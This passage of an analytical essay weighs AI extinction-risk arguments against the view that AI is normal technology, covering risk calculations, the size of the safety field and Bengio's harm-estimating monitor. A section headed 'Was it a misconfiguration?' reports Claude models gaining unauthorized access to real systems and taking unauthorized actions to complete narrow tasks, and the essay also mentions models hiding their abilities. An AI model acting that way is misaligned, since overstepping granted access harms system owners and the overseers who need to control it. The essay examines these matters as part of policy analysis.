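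If the calculation also counts 100 trillion future lives that extinction would prevent, it favors the extinction program whenever the risk exceeds about one in a million. Almost any frightening scenario could then justify the spending, which many philosophers take as a sign that the method is flawed. The calculation with 8 billion people avoids that problem because it favors the program only if the risk is fairly large.

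I think the calculation refutes the claim that the risk isn't worth thinking about. Someone who puts the risk at 5% and thinks the extinction program would cut it by one part in ten thousand should choose that program over one that saves 10,000 lives, and neither number is absurd. Jordan can still defend his priorities by replying that better infrastructure would save far more than 10,000 people. If it saved 100,000 for the same money, the risk would have to exceed 12.5% for the extinction program to be the better choice, assuming the same proportional cut.

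### How much evidence a warning needs

The philosopher Huw Price, who helped found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, argues that scientists should start studying a possible catastrophe on little evidence, long before they have enough to believe the danger is real. They would waste some time and money by studying an imaginary danger, but everyone may die if they dismiss a real one.

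Price also worries about reputation. He argues that a subject can become so embarrassing that good scientists avoid it, and the lack of good research then seems to confirm that there was nothing to study. His example is cold fusion, a supposed source of cheap nuclear energy that most physicists dismissed decades ago. Jordan is a respected scientist, so he may add to this effect when he calls superintelligence science fiction. The effect can't be very strong at the moment, though, because Hinton has a Nobel Prize and still gives the warning.

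Price's argument applies to too many dangers. The world might end in more ways than anyone can study, so we still need some evidence to choose between them. There is now some evidence of danger from AI, such as agents that break rules they understand.

Price's conclusion is also more modest than it sounds. He supports studying extinction risk, which doesn't require extinction to dominate the news. Jordan objects mainly to that dominance, so a small research field that most people never hear about should satisfy both.

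### The size of the field

That described the field quite well until recently. There are no good totals, but people in the field roughly estimate that philanthropists spent a little over $100 million on AI safety in 2024 and that about 1,100 people worked on it full-time in 2025. According to Stanford University's AI Index, corporate investment in AI was about $252 billion in 2024, or roughly $2,500 for every philanthropic dollar spent on safety.

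The comparison is crude, because it leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams and because not all AI safety work is about extinction. Both sides have also grown since. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a critic's list that includes deals by Anthropic for $500 billion of computing power. The company has also given 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, which could greatly increase spending on safety, depending on what the fund supports.

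These figures matter for the distraction claim. If all 1,100 people left to work on medical data, the United States would have about one of them for every five or six hospitals. That would be useful, but it wouldn't create a new engineering discipline. Most of the money and talent Jordan wants is at the companies trying to build AGI, and people who warn about extinction often want those companies to spend less.

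If the whole field cut existential risk by a tenth, the average person in the field would cut the risk by about one part in 11,000. But the tenth is a guess, and the next person to join might contribute much less than the average.

### AI as a normal technology

The best-developed case for relying on ordinary engineering and policy comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without escaping human control. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because inventing a method, turning it into a product and getting people to use it happen at different speeds. They think people will stay in charge and that more and more jobs will consist of controlling AI.

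Narayanan and Kapoor share Jordan's impatience with the idea of superintelligence, and consider the usual conception of it incoherent. Unlike him, they take catastrophic risks seriously enough to propose a policy for them. They want governments to make reducing uncertainty about AI a major goal, and to make society more resilient. A hospital is more resilient to criminals who use AI to attack its computers, for example, if it has backups, fixes its software quickly and can run on paper for a week.

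"AI as Normal Technology" opposes drastic measures that are justified by the difficulty of controlling superintelligence. It argues that if AI turns out to be normal technology, such measures would make its real problems, such as inequality, much worse.

Slow adoption has fitted their forecast well so far. The disproof of the Jacobian conjecture and the Riemann proof don't contradict it, since the forecast allows for AI far more advanced than that of 2025. But they present it as the median outcome and give no probabilities, so it provides very little information about the worst outcomes. Precautions against those outcomes can be worthwhile even if the median forecast is right, just as people buy fire insurance although their houses probably won't burn down.

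Resilience also has a logical limit, because it means being able to recover, and recovery from extinction is impossible. It can still help if smaller failures would have to come before a catastrophe. For example, an AI system might need to break into laboratories or power stations before it could do great harm, and better defenses there would make this harder.

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint article with some of the people behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. The two groups agreed that AI alignment is an unsolved problem, that AI systems shouldn't control critical systems, and that a secret burst of AI self-improvement would be dangerous. They also agreed that if a very strong form of AGI did arrive soon, it wouldn't be a normal technology. Much of their dispute is therefore about what will be built and when.

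### Was it a misconfiguration?

The agent incidents of 2026 test how far ordinary engineering can go. On July 30, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents. A misconfigured test environment run by an outside company had mistakenly given the models internet access. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". That explanation fits Jordan's argument, but Anthropic later walked the letter back.

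By the end of August, Anthropic had a different explanation. *Improving our alignment and security practices* (2026) blames poor operational security, but also the models themselves, which engaged in motivated reasoning and were willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

A fourth incident makes it hard to blame the test environment alone. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorized actions. As in the other three incidents, it was running without its usual safeguards against hacking, so better engineering might still have prevented the harm. But engineers also need a model that behaves well when the restrictions on it have gaps.

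Training such a model may or may not count as ordinary engineering. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic could probably manage safety if it mainly requires operational excellence and people who care. If the problems go well beyond that, he thinks "things look rather grim for everyone." Jordan's position is close to the first possibility, but he leaves out the second.

Jordan treats Bengio more mildly than he treats Hinton. Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit whose backers, Goldman reported, include the Gates Foundation and funders focused on existential risk. LawZero is developing what Bengio calls Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. One use would be to estimate the probability that another agent's next action will cause harm, and to block the action if that probability is too high.

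This looks a lot like Jordan's own advice to build checks around systems that nobody fully understands. He gave Machine Learning Street Talk the example of a bank that uses a large model to refuse a loan. The customer could learn something from the cases of 50 similar applicants, some of whom got the loan, but wouldn't want a diagram of the model's circuits. Bengio's monitor would also be a separate system that makes an opaque one safer to use. It needs well-calibrated probabilities. Jordan's colleagues know how to test calibration, but rare disasters provide few test cases.

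### Labor, capital and a wider idea of safety

Some existential risk researchers would say that Jordan's greater worry, the relation between labor and capital, could itself lead to catastrophe. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI filled these roles, ordinary people could gradually lose their influence without any machine rebelling. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh similarly distinguishes a sudden catastrophe from an accumulation of smaller harms that eventually leaves society unable to recover.

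If they are right, the markets Jordan wants, in which people get paid for their data and music, might reduce existential risk as well as poverty. Such markets would help only as long as people had something to sell that AI couldn't produce more cheaply.

Kasirzadeh and Bálint Gyevnár have also argued that AI safety should cover all harms, not just extinction. They point out that much safety research already deals with practical matters such as reliability, and that a narrow focus on extinction can put off people who would otherwise contribute. Jordan, who told Machine Learning Street Talk that "AI safety" is a buzzword, might find a broader field easier to join. But it's harder for a funder to decide what to pay for first in a field that covers everything. A biased hiring program and a model that hides its abilities need different experts, and a budget of $100 million won't pay for much work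 on either if it has to cover both.

### What both sides could accept

People who disagree about the size of the risk can still want the same thing for different reasons.

| Measure | Reason if the risk is small | Reason if the risk is large |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human approval before agents can control power grids or hospital equipment | Prevents accidents | Keeps dangerous tools from a misaligned system |
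| Backups and spare capacity in essential services | Limits the damage from failures and crime | Makes a wider attack harder |
| Monitors with tested probabilities of harm | Catches costly mistakes | May catch sabotage |
| Public measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research | Helps governments plan for change | Warns of runaway progress |

They are less likely to agree about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Jordan told Cerf that such models from China let companies manage AI themselves without sending money to OpenAI or Anthropic. This would spread power more widely, which should appeal to anyone worried about capital. But a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, which is a serious problem if the model turns out to be dangerous. The case for keeping the weights secret therefore gets stronger as the danger increases.

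They must also disagree about halting the training of the most advanced models. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% could find a few years' delay well worthwhile, while someone who thinks the risk is science fiction would see only drawbacks. Jordan's own premises make those drawbacks look smaller, because if hospitals and transport systems don't need human-like AI, engineers could keep improving them during a halt. He could more plausibly object that governments would need sweeping powers to enforce it, or that it would protect the companies already in the lead.

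The two sides could instead agree now on what would trigger a halt, such as new generations of models arriving faster than anyone can test them. If Jordan is right, this will never happen, so he would give up almost nothing by agreeing. But outsiders would need to be able to check the measurement, which Anthropic can currently redact.
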